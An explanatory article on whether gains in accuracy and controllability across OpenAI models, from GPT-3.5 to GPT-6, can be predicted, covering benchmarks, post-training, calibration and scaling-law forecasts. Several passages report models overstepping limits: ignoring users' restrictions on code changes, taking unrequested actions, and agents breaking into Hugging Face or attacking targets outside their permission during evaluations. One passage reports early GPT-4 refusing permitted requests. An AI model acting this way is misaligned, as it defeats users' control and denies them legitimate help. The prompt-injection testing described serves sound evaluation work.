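# How predictable are gains in accuracy and controllability from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and its successors?

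## What do accuracy and controllability mean, and what changes between model generations?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a large amount of it, and can then answer questions, write, and carry out tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it was plainly better than the previous model, GPT-3.5. On the simulated bar exam in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-3.5 scored among the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 among the top tenth. Many people extrapolated from those two results to GPT-5 and GPT-6, expecting each new model to make fewer mistakes and follow its user's instructions more exactly. The question is whether that trend continues, what produces the gains, and how much of them comes from building bigger models.

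### Accuracy and abstention

Accuracy is the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right, and factual accuracy is accuracy on questions of fact. A model can also decline to answer or say that it does not know, which researchers call abstention. Each response to a factual question is therefore right, wrong or an abstention, and accuracy alone does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

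Suppose two models take the same 100 questions. Model A answers 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. Model B also answers 60 correctly, but it answers only 10 wrongly and abstains on the other 30. Both have an accuracy of 60%, yet A gives four times as many wrong answers. Wrong answers can also increase when accuracy rises. If a successor to B answered 65 questions correctly and 30 wrongly and abstained on 5, its accuracy would be five points higher than B's, but it would give three times as many wrong answers.

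The hallucination rate, the share of answers that are false, depends on the denominator. B's 10 wrong answers are 10% of all the questions but 14% of the 70 it attempted. Developers also count errors by claim or by whole response, and the choice can change the result considerably. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the model, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. For example, if 5% of claims were false, independently of one another, and each response contained ten claims, about 40% of responses would contain at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the share of false claims fell to 4% but responses grew to twelve claims, the figure would still be 39%. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in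 which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, so the results describe hard cases rather than ordinary use.

Even the word "hallucination" can mean different things. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes an internal hallucination benchmark on which the new model scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. That benchmark appears to count false statements the model makes about its own abilities, a much narrower category than false statements about the world.

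### Controllability and its parts

Controllability is how reliably a model does what its user or developer asks, in the way they ask and within the limits they set. It has at least four parts.

The simplest form of controllability is following explicit instructions about format and content, such as "answer in a table" or "change only this file". When OpenAI replayed its own staff's coding sessions with GPT-5.5, it found that the model was more likely than GPT-5.4 to ignore users' limits on what kinds of code changes it could make.

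Keeping to an instruction over a long conversation is harder. OpenAI says that models before GPT-6 Astra sometimes mistook a correction in the middle of a task for a new goal, and so lost track of the original request or of limits the user had set earlier. Models can also lose track of instructions because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. Whenever a session outgrows it, the software condenses the earlier part into a summary, which can leave out important details.

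Controllability also includes how a model ranks conflicting instructions. A developer who builds a product on a model writes a system message, which gives the model instructions before the user does. The user may ask for something the system message forbids. A web page or e-mail that the model opens may also contain commands planted by a stranger, which security researchers call a prompt injection. OpenAI trains its models on an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions override the user's and outside text has no authority.

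Finally, a controllable model stays within the scope of the request. Someone who asks why a program fails may not want it rewritten. GPT-5.5 also had trouble with this, sometimes taking action when the user was only asking a question.

A model can improve on one part of controllability and get worse on another, as GPT-5.6 did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test of resistance to prompt injections hidden in search results and software tool output. GPT-5.4 scored 0.697 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, scored 0.910. In coding tasks, however, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had requested, although this remained rare.

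Two months later, the result on scope was the opposite. OpenAI had built a new test after its own agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The test gives a model a hacking task that is very hard or impossible and checks whether the model strays outside the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public product, strayed 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The change is large, but it comes from one test that OpenAI designed itself, and it is weaker evidence about everyday overreach, such as the unwanted edit to a file.

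A single overall score can hide these differences. OpenAI showed human judges pairs of responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and asked whether each was what the user would have wanted. The judges preferred GPT-4's response on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. Accuracy, format, tone and restraint all affect such a judgement, and the percentage doesn't show how much each contributed.

### How developers make a chat model

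Training happens in stages, and a new generation can differ from the last in any of them.

Pre-training is the first and most general stage of training. It adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet and licensed collections. The loss is the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce a second question, as if continuing an exam paper.

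The stages after pre-training are called post-training. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the base model on example answers, which teaches it to respond to requests as an assistant would. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make the model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer when they compare several. GPT-4 went through pre-training and RLHF. OpenAI's more recent models also go through reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains them to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI says this teaches models to try different strategies and notice their own mistakes. Models trained this way are called reasoning models.

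People who say that "scale" drives progress usually mean the scale of pre-training, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training (training compute), along with the larger model and additional data that more compute makes possible. Reasoning models have made the term less precise, because developers can now also use more compute for reinforcement learning or let the finished model reason for longer about each question. The same model's accuracy can then vary with how long it reasons. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published curves across levels of "reasoning effort" instead of a single score, while the GPT-6 Astra tables give each model's best result at any level. A difference between two generations may therefore reflect both a better model and longer reasoning.

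Outsiders can rarely tell which stage of training changed. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. It used the same text to describe how it trained GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, changing only the model name. It attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to act as people intend), but doesn't say how much each contributed.

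### The OpenAI line and its numbers

| Model | Release | Description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | Model behind the first versions of ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Pre-training and RLHF; accepts images as well as text |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | Chat model without the reasoning stage |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Start of the GPT-5 series of reasoning models |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Reasoning model for coding, research and office work |
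| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | A flagship, a cheaper model and a cheaper, faster one still |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | New flagship, priced above Sol |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 2026 | Cheaper models in the GPT-6 family |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Upgrades to both, with a lower price for Astra |

The dates are somewhat approximate because OpenAI released the models in stages. It began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026), two weeks before it published the system card. It released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and to paying customers over the following days. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety testing.

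A version number is a product decision and doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of compute or improvement. "GPT-6" covers models whose prices differ a hundredfold, from $0.10 per million input tokens for Luna to $10 for Astra. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*, noted at their release on 22 September that Sol and Luna are both less powerful than Astra. A higher number doesn't necessarily mean a stronger model, either. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Terra as competitive with the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. On a test of factual errors, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), Luna needed its higher effort settings to match GPT-5.6 Sol, though at about a hundredth of the cost. In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, OpenAI says the model "nearly matches" GPT-6 Astra for a fifth of the price.

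Price also changes between versions. Willison (2026) covered the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. The model costs a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes both new models as giving better results with fewer output tokens.

How much a new model appears to improve also depends on the test. In one announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, up from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same announcement, the score on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, rose from 60.9 to 61.2.

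The same label can also refer to more than one model. The GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat differs slightly from the one OpenAI sells to developers. When OpenAI compares a new model with an old one, it uses a recent version of the old one, whose scores may have changed since launch. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and ended tasks too soon, despite its impressive benchmark results. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, OpenAI replied that some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements.

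### Three senses of "predictable"

People who argue over whether GPT-5 was predictable may have different things in mind.

A developer can predict a large model's loss or accuracy from small training runs. It trains a series of small models by the same method, fits a formula that relates their results to training compute (a scaling law), and uses the formula to calculate the value for the large model. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of a programming test this way, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, and recorded the prediction before GPT-4's training ended. The approach assumes that the training method stays the same as models grow, so it can't predict the effect of a training stage that the small models didn't go through. It also can't predict when gains will arrive.

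OpenAI forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour when the model already existed. The company took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new last reply to each, and counted how many replies broke its content rules. When it tested this method on GPT-5.5, whose true rates it knew, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. The method is useful before a release, but it requires a trained model, so it can't predict what a larger model will be like before anyone pays to train it.

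Forecasting from a trend over time doesn't require access to the developer's small models. Forecasters plot the scores of successive models against their release dates and extend the line. They use dates rather than version numbers because the gaps between versions vary: about two years separate GPT-4 from GPT-4.5, but little more than four months separate GPT-5.5 from GPT-6 Astra. The trend reflects every cause of improvement, including new training methods and longer thinking. That makes it robust in one respect, but it doesn't explain why scores should keep rising. The method also stops working once scores reach the test's maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, so its successors can gain at most two percentage points on it.

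The remaining sense is a person's forecast of what a future model will do. The forecaster may use a scaling law, a trend, or neither. Others can check the forecast only if it includes a test and a date, and "GPT-5 will hallucinate much less" includes neither. A forecast about GPT-5 can also be wrong even when the forecaster is right about the technology, because OpenAI decides which model to call GPT-5.

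## How much better was GPT-4 than GPT-3.5, and at which stage of training did the gains appear?

In OpenAI's 2023 comparison, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on most tests, often by a wide margin. It did about as well on multiple-choice exams before RLHF as after it, but its gains in resisting popular misconceptions and refusing forbidden requests appeared mainly in post-training. These scores are now dated, as GPT-6 Astra has achieved a near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4, which has far harder problems than any in that comparison.

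### Benchmarks and exams

OpenAI tested both models on public benchmarks, standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. The last column of the table is calculated from the two scores.

| Benchmark | Content | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Fall in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% | 55% |
| ARC | Harder grade-school science questions | 85.2% | 96.3% | 75% |
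| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | 85.5% | 95.3% | 68% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 81.6% | 87.5% | 32% |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 48.1% | 67.0% | 36% |
| GSM-8K | Grade-school mathematics | 57.1% | 92.0% | 81% |

The size of the improvement depends on whether it is measured in points gained or in errors eliminated. GPT-4 scored 11 points higher than GPT-3.5 on ARC and 19 points higher on HumanEval, but it eliminated three quarters of the errors on ARC and only about a third on HumanEval.

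The GSM-8K gain is the largest and the least representative. OpenAI included some of that benchmark's training questions in GPT-4's pre-training data, along with questions from a similar collection called MATH. The test questions were not included, but GPT-4 had been trained on the same kind of problem, and OpenAI advises treating the score as something between a test of general ability and the result of tuning for the benchmark. OpenAI also lists step-by-step prompting for GPT-4's score but not for GPT-3.5's. On HumanEval, about a quarter of the test problems appeared in the pre-training data. That mattered less than one might expect, since GPT-4 still solved 65.6% of the rest.

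OpenAI also gave both models simulated versions of exams that people take. On the LSAT, the US law school admission test, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 40th percentile of test takers and GPT-4 at about the 88th. On the semifinal of the US biology olympiad, the score rose from roughly the 32nd percentile to the 99th. On the exam for Advanced Placement (AP) calculus, a university-level course for school pupils, the grade rose from 1, the lowest, to 4 out of 5.

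Other exams showed no gain. Both models got the top grade in AP art history, psychology and environmental science, so GPT-4 had no room to improve. Both got 2 out of 5 in AP English language and AP English literature, and 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. GPT-4 had plenty of room to improve on these three, which all involve essays. Both models ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. GPT-4 scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, but the difference amounted to one question out of 25.

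GPT-4's bar exam result drew the most attention. It scored 298 out of 400, while GPT-3.5 scored 213. These scores are more informative than the percentiles, because 298 is close to the 90th percentile only among February candidates, most of whom are retaking an exam they failed in July. Among first-time takers, GPT-4 would be nearer the 62nd percentile and GPT-3.5 around the 2nd. That is still an enormous gain, but it does not show that GPT-4 did better than nine in ten lawyers.

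The comparison is also complicated because GPT-3.5 could not process images. When a multiple-choice question included a chart, the model received a placeholder with a meaningless file name, and OpenAI treats its scores on such exams as a lower bound. The effect of missing images was mostly small. On the quantitative section of the GRE, GPT-4 scored 163 with images and 157 without them, while GPT-3.5 scored 147.

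### Factual accuracy

OpenAI tested factual accuracy with its own questions, in nine categories, which it had designed to cause models to make mistakes. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5. OpenAI described the same result as "40% higher" in its launch announcement. If both figures are right, GPT-3.5 answered a little under 50% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 about two thirds.

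A second internal test measured how well a model avoids adding information when it must rely only on material it has been given, such as an article to summarise. GPT-4 scored 29 points higher than GPT-3.5.

Both results probably overstate GPT-4's improvement somewhat, because its training targeted the same mistakes. OpenAI built its test of false statements about the world from real responses that had been flagged as untrue. It also collected ChatGPT responses that users had flagged and used them, with comparisons by human labellers, to train the reward model, the program that scores answers during RLHF. For the second kind of error, GPT-4 generated training data by answering a prompt, listing the unsupported statements in its answer and rewriting the answer without them. The two versions then served as a worse and a better response. GPT-4 was also the judge in the automatic part of the evaluation,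 and it may overlook the same errors when judging as it does when writing, although OpenAI also used human evaluators.

### Following requests and keeping to limits

In the broadest measure of controllability, people preferred GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. OpenAI took the prompts from users of ChatGPT and of its service for developers. Labellers saw one response from each model, in random order, without knowing which model had written which. OpenAI had removed sensitive and disallowed requests, very short messages such as greetings, and overly common prompts. This filtering makes sense for comparing how well models carry out real work, but it excludes much casual conversation, where OpenAI found the difference between the two models subtle.

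GPT-4's margin also depended on which GPT-3.5 model the labellers saw. They preferred GPT-4 to the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo on 61.1% of prompts, which is 11 points above an even split, down from 20 points against the earlier model. Much of the apparent jump between generations may therefore have happened within the GPT-3.5 generation.

OpenAI separately measured how well the models followed its content policy. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and it followed the policy 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

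These tests measure whether a model stays within its developer's limits, which is only one part of controllability, and a model could get a perfect score on the first by refusing everything. An early version of GPT-4 did sometimes refuse permitted requests. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, for example, it declined as though the request were illegal. OpenAI then rewarded the model for answering permitted requests as well as for refusing forbidden ones, partly through rule-based reward models, and the launch version suggested places to look. OpenAI chose these examples to illustrate the change, so they don't show how common either mistake was.

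Developers could also now control GPT-4's style and task through a system message, whereas the original ChatGPT had a fixed tone and level of detail. OpenAI acknowledged that system messages were also the easiest way to get the model to break its rules.

### What the base model could already do

To test whether RLHF had changed GPT-4's abilities, OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams on both the base model and the model after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

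Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average did. The RLHF model did better than the base model on 13 exams and worse on 15. It gained 13 points in AP chemistry and lost 13 in AP microeconomics. Some of this is noise, since the microeconomics test had only 30 questions and the loss amounted to four of them. The gains and losses were similar in size and showed no clear pattern by subject, which suggests that RLHF left exam accuracy roughly unchanged. Preserving that accuracy may have taken effort, because OpenAI says that RLHF lowers exam scores unless developers work to prevent it.

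The benchmark gains over GPT-3.5 were also present by the end of pre-training. OpenAI ran MMLU, HumanEval and the other benchmarks in the table on GPT-4's base model, so GPT-4's RLHF did not contribute to the rise from 70.0% to 86.4% on MMLU.

An ordinary user would have struggled to get at the base model's knowledge, however, because a base model does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI's exam prompts began with several worked questions, each with an explanation and an answer, and the model continued the pattern. Post-training made the knowledge easy to use, a large practical improvement that multiple-choice scores do not measure. Post-training may matter more for essays and other free responses, but OpenAI did not compare the base and post-trained models on those because its method of collecting answers favoured a model that follows instructions.

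GPT-4's pre-training differed from GPT-3.5's in more than model size. In an interview at the launch, Jakub Pachocki, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the larger model and the larger amount of pre-training data seemed to be part of the explanation for GPT-4's greater accuracy (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe...'*). But OpenAI had also added mathematics problems to the data and corrected faults in its training system after using GPT-3.5 as a "test run". Since OpenAI disclosed neither model's size nor the compute used to train it, nobody outside the company can work out how much of the 16-point gain on MMLU came from scale. Even with those numbers, comparing two models that differ in several ways at once would not separate the causes.

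### What post-training added

The pattern is different on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs questions with false answers that are common in ordinary text. For example, a model asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks has to reject the proverb and choose "yes". GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF, GPT-4 was far ahead.

The difference makes sense given what each stage trains a model to do. Pre-training teaches a model to predict likely text, and the proverb is a very likely continuation whether or not it is true. A base model can therefore produce the familiar phrase even when it contains the correct information. Post-training can make the accurate answer more likely without adding any knowledge. It can therefore improve factual accuracy as well as control, because some accuracy depends on which of several available answers the model has learned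 to give.

OpenAI gave two accounts of the TruthfulQA gain that are hard to reconcile. In the launch announcement, it said it had applied the same RLHF process as for GPT-3.5. If so, the same post-training got much more out of a better base model, and the two stages cannot be credited separately. In the safety report published with GPT-4, OpenAI instead emphasised new training against hallucinations, which it said raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%. Both accounts could be partly true if "the same process" meant the general method and not the data. Another reason for caution is that OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

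The interviews at launch mostly supported the second account. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." Ryan Lowe, who co-led the company's alignment team, said OpenAI had spent about six months fine-tuning GPT-4 after pre-training, using human ratings of its responses and feedback from ChatGPT users. It had also trained the model on more examples of accurate question-answering and on simulated conversations generated by GPT-4. Pachocki's explanation fits the exam results and Lowe's fits TruthfulQA, but none of the three estimated how much any one cause contributed.

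For refusals, the best evidence comes from two versions of GPT-4. The early version was trained to follow instructions, and the launch version was trained further to be helpful and harmless. When asked how to make a bomb, the early version offered general considerations, while the launch version refused. OpenAI reported that the launch version was much safer in most cases. Because both versions shared the same pre-training, the improvement must have come from the later training.

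The 70.2% preference result is harder to assign to a stage of training because it compares two finished models. The advantage could come from a better base model, better post-training or both. Separating these would require testing each base model with each version of the post-training, and OpenAI did not publish such a test. In a demonstration for Kahn, GPT-4 summarised an article using only words that began with "G", which Sutskever said GPT-3.5 would have failed to do. The task requires a tendency to obey odd rules, which post-training encourages, but also a large vocabulary and enough skill to keep the summary coherent. A weaker model might follow instructions less well simply because it lacks the ability to carry them out.

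### What post-training damaged

RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam accuracy, but it worsened the model's calibration, which is the match between its confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80%.

OpenAI measured the model's calibration on a subset of MMLU. For each question, it recorded the probability the model gave to each of the options A, B, C and D, grouped the options by probability, and checked how often those in each group were correct. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct, but the match was significantly worse after post-training.

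Training can make a model overconfident without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 75% confidence in each answer and gets 75 right. Its confidence is accurate on average. If training raises its confidence to 95% and it still gets 75 right, anyone who relies on the 95% will check too few answers. A system that abstains whenever confidence is below 90% would have abstained on all 100 questions before this training, but would now answer all of them, including the 25 it gets wrong.

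Later research has found the same problem in other models. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), open models became overconfident on MMLU after instruction fine-tuning, regardless of the instruction data used. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its wording. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with at most a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but instruction-trained models often were not. Size made little difference to the base models' calibration, so GPT-4's good calibration before post-training was not due to its scale.

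The chat format may be part of the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had tested instruction-trained models only in conversation, so they could not separate the effect of the training from that of the format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), such models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

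Training a model to follow instructions need not damage its calibration this much. Label smoothing, which treats the example answer in fine-tuning as very probably right instead of certainly right, reduced calibration error in the 2025 experiments on open models and barely changed accuracy. Reasoning before answering can also harm calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, even base models that were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered at once became poorly calibrated when they worked through the steps first. OpenAI's models since GPT-5 can also reason before answering, and they may have the same problem when they do. But OpenAI does not release their base models, so outsiders cannot repeat the before-and-after comparison that it published for GPT-4.

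## Can a model's accuracy be predicted before it is trained?

Developers can predict a model's accuracy to some extent before training it. By first training a series of small models, they can forecast a large base model's loss to within a fraction of a percent. Forecasts of accuracy on a particular test are less reliable. In recent experiments with open models, they missed by less than one percentage point on some tests and by more than ten on others, and they can fail completely when the small models score close to zero. Nearly all of this research concerns base models, and post-training can change scores substantially without any change in pre-training compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out. The results therefore apply mainly to gains like GPT-4's on MMLU, which were already present at the end of pre-training.

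### From compute to loss

Researchers have known since at least the 1990s that a learning program's error tends to fall along a regular curve as its training data grows. According to Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Kaplan and colleagues gave these curves the name "scaling laws" in 2020 and worked out what they implied for language models. A common form is:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

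L is the loss at the end of training and C is the training compute. The researcher chooses a, b and c so that the curve passes as closely as possible through the results of the small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows.

The last term, c, is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of training would let a model reliably predict which name follows "My sister is called". Even a perfect model would therefore make some prediction errors, and c is the estimate of their average size.

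Suppose a is 0.3, b is −0.1 and c is 0.9, with compute measured as a fraction of the large model's. The loss is then 1.65 at a ten-thousandth of the compute, 1.50 at a thousandth and 1.20 at the full amount. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the gap between the loss and 0.9, so each reduction in loss is smaller than the last. A forecaster who fitted a pure power law, without c, to the first two values would predict a loss of about 1.1 for the large model, which is too low compared with 1.20.

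Compute can also be split in different ways. A common estimate is that C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer can therefore spend the same compute on a large model that reads little text or a small model that reads a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) gave each its own term:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

E is again the irreducible loss. If the model is too small, adding data eventually stops helping because the first term remains, and the second term likewise limits the gain from adding parameters when there is too little data. A rule of thumb from that work is that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train smaller models on far more data than that because smaller models are cheaper to run. For example, the Allen Institute for AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens, which is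 more than 500 per parameter. The simpler formula, which uses only compute, works when the developer keeps this ratio constant across all the models.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using results from the run. It fitted the constants a, b and c in the formula to models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, so memorised text could not lower the loss.

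OpenAI said the prediction was highly accurate and published a graph, but did not give the size of the error or the fitted values. In a newer open project, the Marin team built Delphi, a series of models trained by one recipe at increasing amounts of compute, and publicly recorded a forecast of the largest model's loss before training it. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one of the smaller models, the forecast loss for the 25-billion-parameter model was within 0.2% of the actual value. The team used 300 times less compute for the forecast than for the final run, so this was a shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's.

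A developer can't train a model as expensive as GPT-4 several times to find the best settings, so OpenAI designed its training system to behave consistently across model sizes. Comparing the final run with the forecast made OpenAI more confident that the training had worked.

But a loss value doesn't tell anyone what a model can do, so OpenAI also forecast results on the HumanEval programming problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that produce working code. OpenAI used this formula:

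−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k)

The E means an average over problems. The logarithm of a pass rate below 100% is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side of the equation positive. The left side falls towards zero as the model improves. With logarithms, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, which makes progress visible in small models that still fail nearly every time.

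The logarithm of a pass rate is also undefined when the rate is zero. A small model that never solves a problem in testing might have a true pass rate of one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the two lead to very different forecasts. OpenAI therefore used the method only on problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six buckets by how well smaller models had done on them. It then fitted the curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended.

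The published graph shows the third-easiest bucket, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI said its forecasts for the other buckets were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted, and OpenAI did not explain why.

This is good evidence because OpenAI recorded the forecast early and couldn't adjust it to fit the result, but it is narrow. The method left out the problems that small models could not solve, and those are where people would most like to know what a larger model will do. The forecast also covered only one kind of task. OpenAI's report contains no similar forecast for the bar exam, factual accuracy or how often people would prefer GPT-4's responses. OpenAI said it wanted to register predictions for more capabilities before future training runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

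### A worked example

This example applies OpenAI's formula to invented numbers, with compute (C) expressed as a fraction of GPT-4's. The left side of the formula is 2.0 for a model with C = 0.0001 and 1.26 for a model with C = 0.001. These values correspond to typical pass rates of about 14% and 28%.

Increasing compute tenfold reduced the left side from 2.0 to 1.26, a factor of about 1.59. Since 1.59 is approximately 10^0.2, k is about 0.2. Reaching GPT-4's compute takes three more tenfold increases, so the forecaster divides 1.26 by 1.59 three times and gets about 0.32. Reversing the logarithm gives e^(−0.32), or a typical pass rate of about 73%.

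"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which comes from averaging logarithms. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 40% of the time, its ordinary average is 65% but its geometric mean is 60%. The forecast is therefore not directly comparable with a normal HumanEval score, even for the same problems.

Now suppose the estimate of k is slightly wrong. The table changes only k and keeps the starting value of 2.0 at C = 0.0001.

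| k | Left side at C = 1 | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.38 | 68% |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 0.22 | 0.26 | 77% |

A small measurement error is enough to change k this much. With k at 0.18, the second small model's typical pass rate would have been 27% instead of 28%, and with k at 0.22 it would have been 30%. A difference of less than two points in the small model's pass rate shifts the forecast by four or five points.

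Extrapolating over a shorter distance also narrows the range of predictions. If the forecaster trusts the measurement at C = 0.001 and extrapolates from there, the same two values of k give 70% and 76%. Training more small models reduces the effect of measurement error, but it doesn't help if the curve changes shape above the largest of them.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Loss is an average over a very large number of token predictions, so small random changes mostly cancel out. OpenAI chose loss for the first forecast because it is less noisy than other measures. Accuracy depends on comparatively few questions and changes only when a final answer switches between wrong and right.

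A model can improve steadily at the individual steps of a problem while its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. If an arithmetic problem has ten steps that must all be correct, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves the whole problem about 0.1% of the time. At 70% per step, it solves the problem about 3% of the time. Between 80% and 95% per step, its accuracy rises from 11% to 60%.

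Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. The usual method takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 20% and a wrong one 50%. A larger model gives them 38% and 40%, and a still larger one 40% and 38%. Nearly all the improvement came in the first step, but only the second changed the score. Loss on the correct answer also doesn't measure how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options, which can determine whether the model's answer is right. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier research that attributes the weaker link between loss and accuracy to this way of choosing an answer.

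Small models may also get multiple-choice questions wrong because they can't follow the answer format. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that models can't reliably answer with a letter such as "B" until they have several billion parameters. Below that size, a score near 25% on four-option questions may reveal very little about what the model knows.

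On some tasks, larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. One example is Hindsight Neglect, from a contest to find such tasks. Each question describes a bet and its result, and asks whether the person made the right decision. The correct answer depends on the odds when the person placed the bet, regardless of the result. Accuracy fell as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted that it would do badly. One possible explanation is that medium-sized models were able to use the result of the bet but not yet able to exclude it when judging the decision.

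### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues (2022) described "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models and appear in larger ones. On tasks that test these abilities, models below a certain size score near chance, and their scores do not improve with size. If that is right, a forecaster with only small models has no trend to extrapolate and may not know that an improvement is coming.

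Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the sudden jump can come from how researchers score the task. If they gave credit for each correct step in the ten-step problem, instead of all-or-nothing credit, scores would rise steadily rather than jump. Delphi's results fit this explanation. Below about 10²¹ operations (FLOP) of training compute, its models' accuracy stays near chance while the probabilities they assign to correct answers improve smoothly.

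Accuracy can also seem to jump because researchers have tested too few models. If five models span a many-thousandfold range of compute, a steep but smooth curve may look like a break. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto checked this by testing 77 open base models on four tasks from Wei's list: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. Scores on all four tasks followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and the weaker models' scores were often sufficient to forecast where the steep part would begin.

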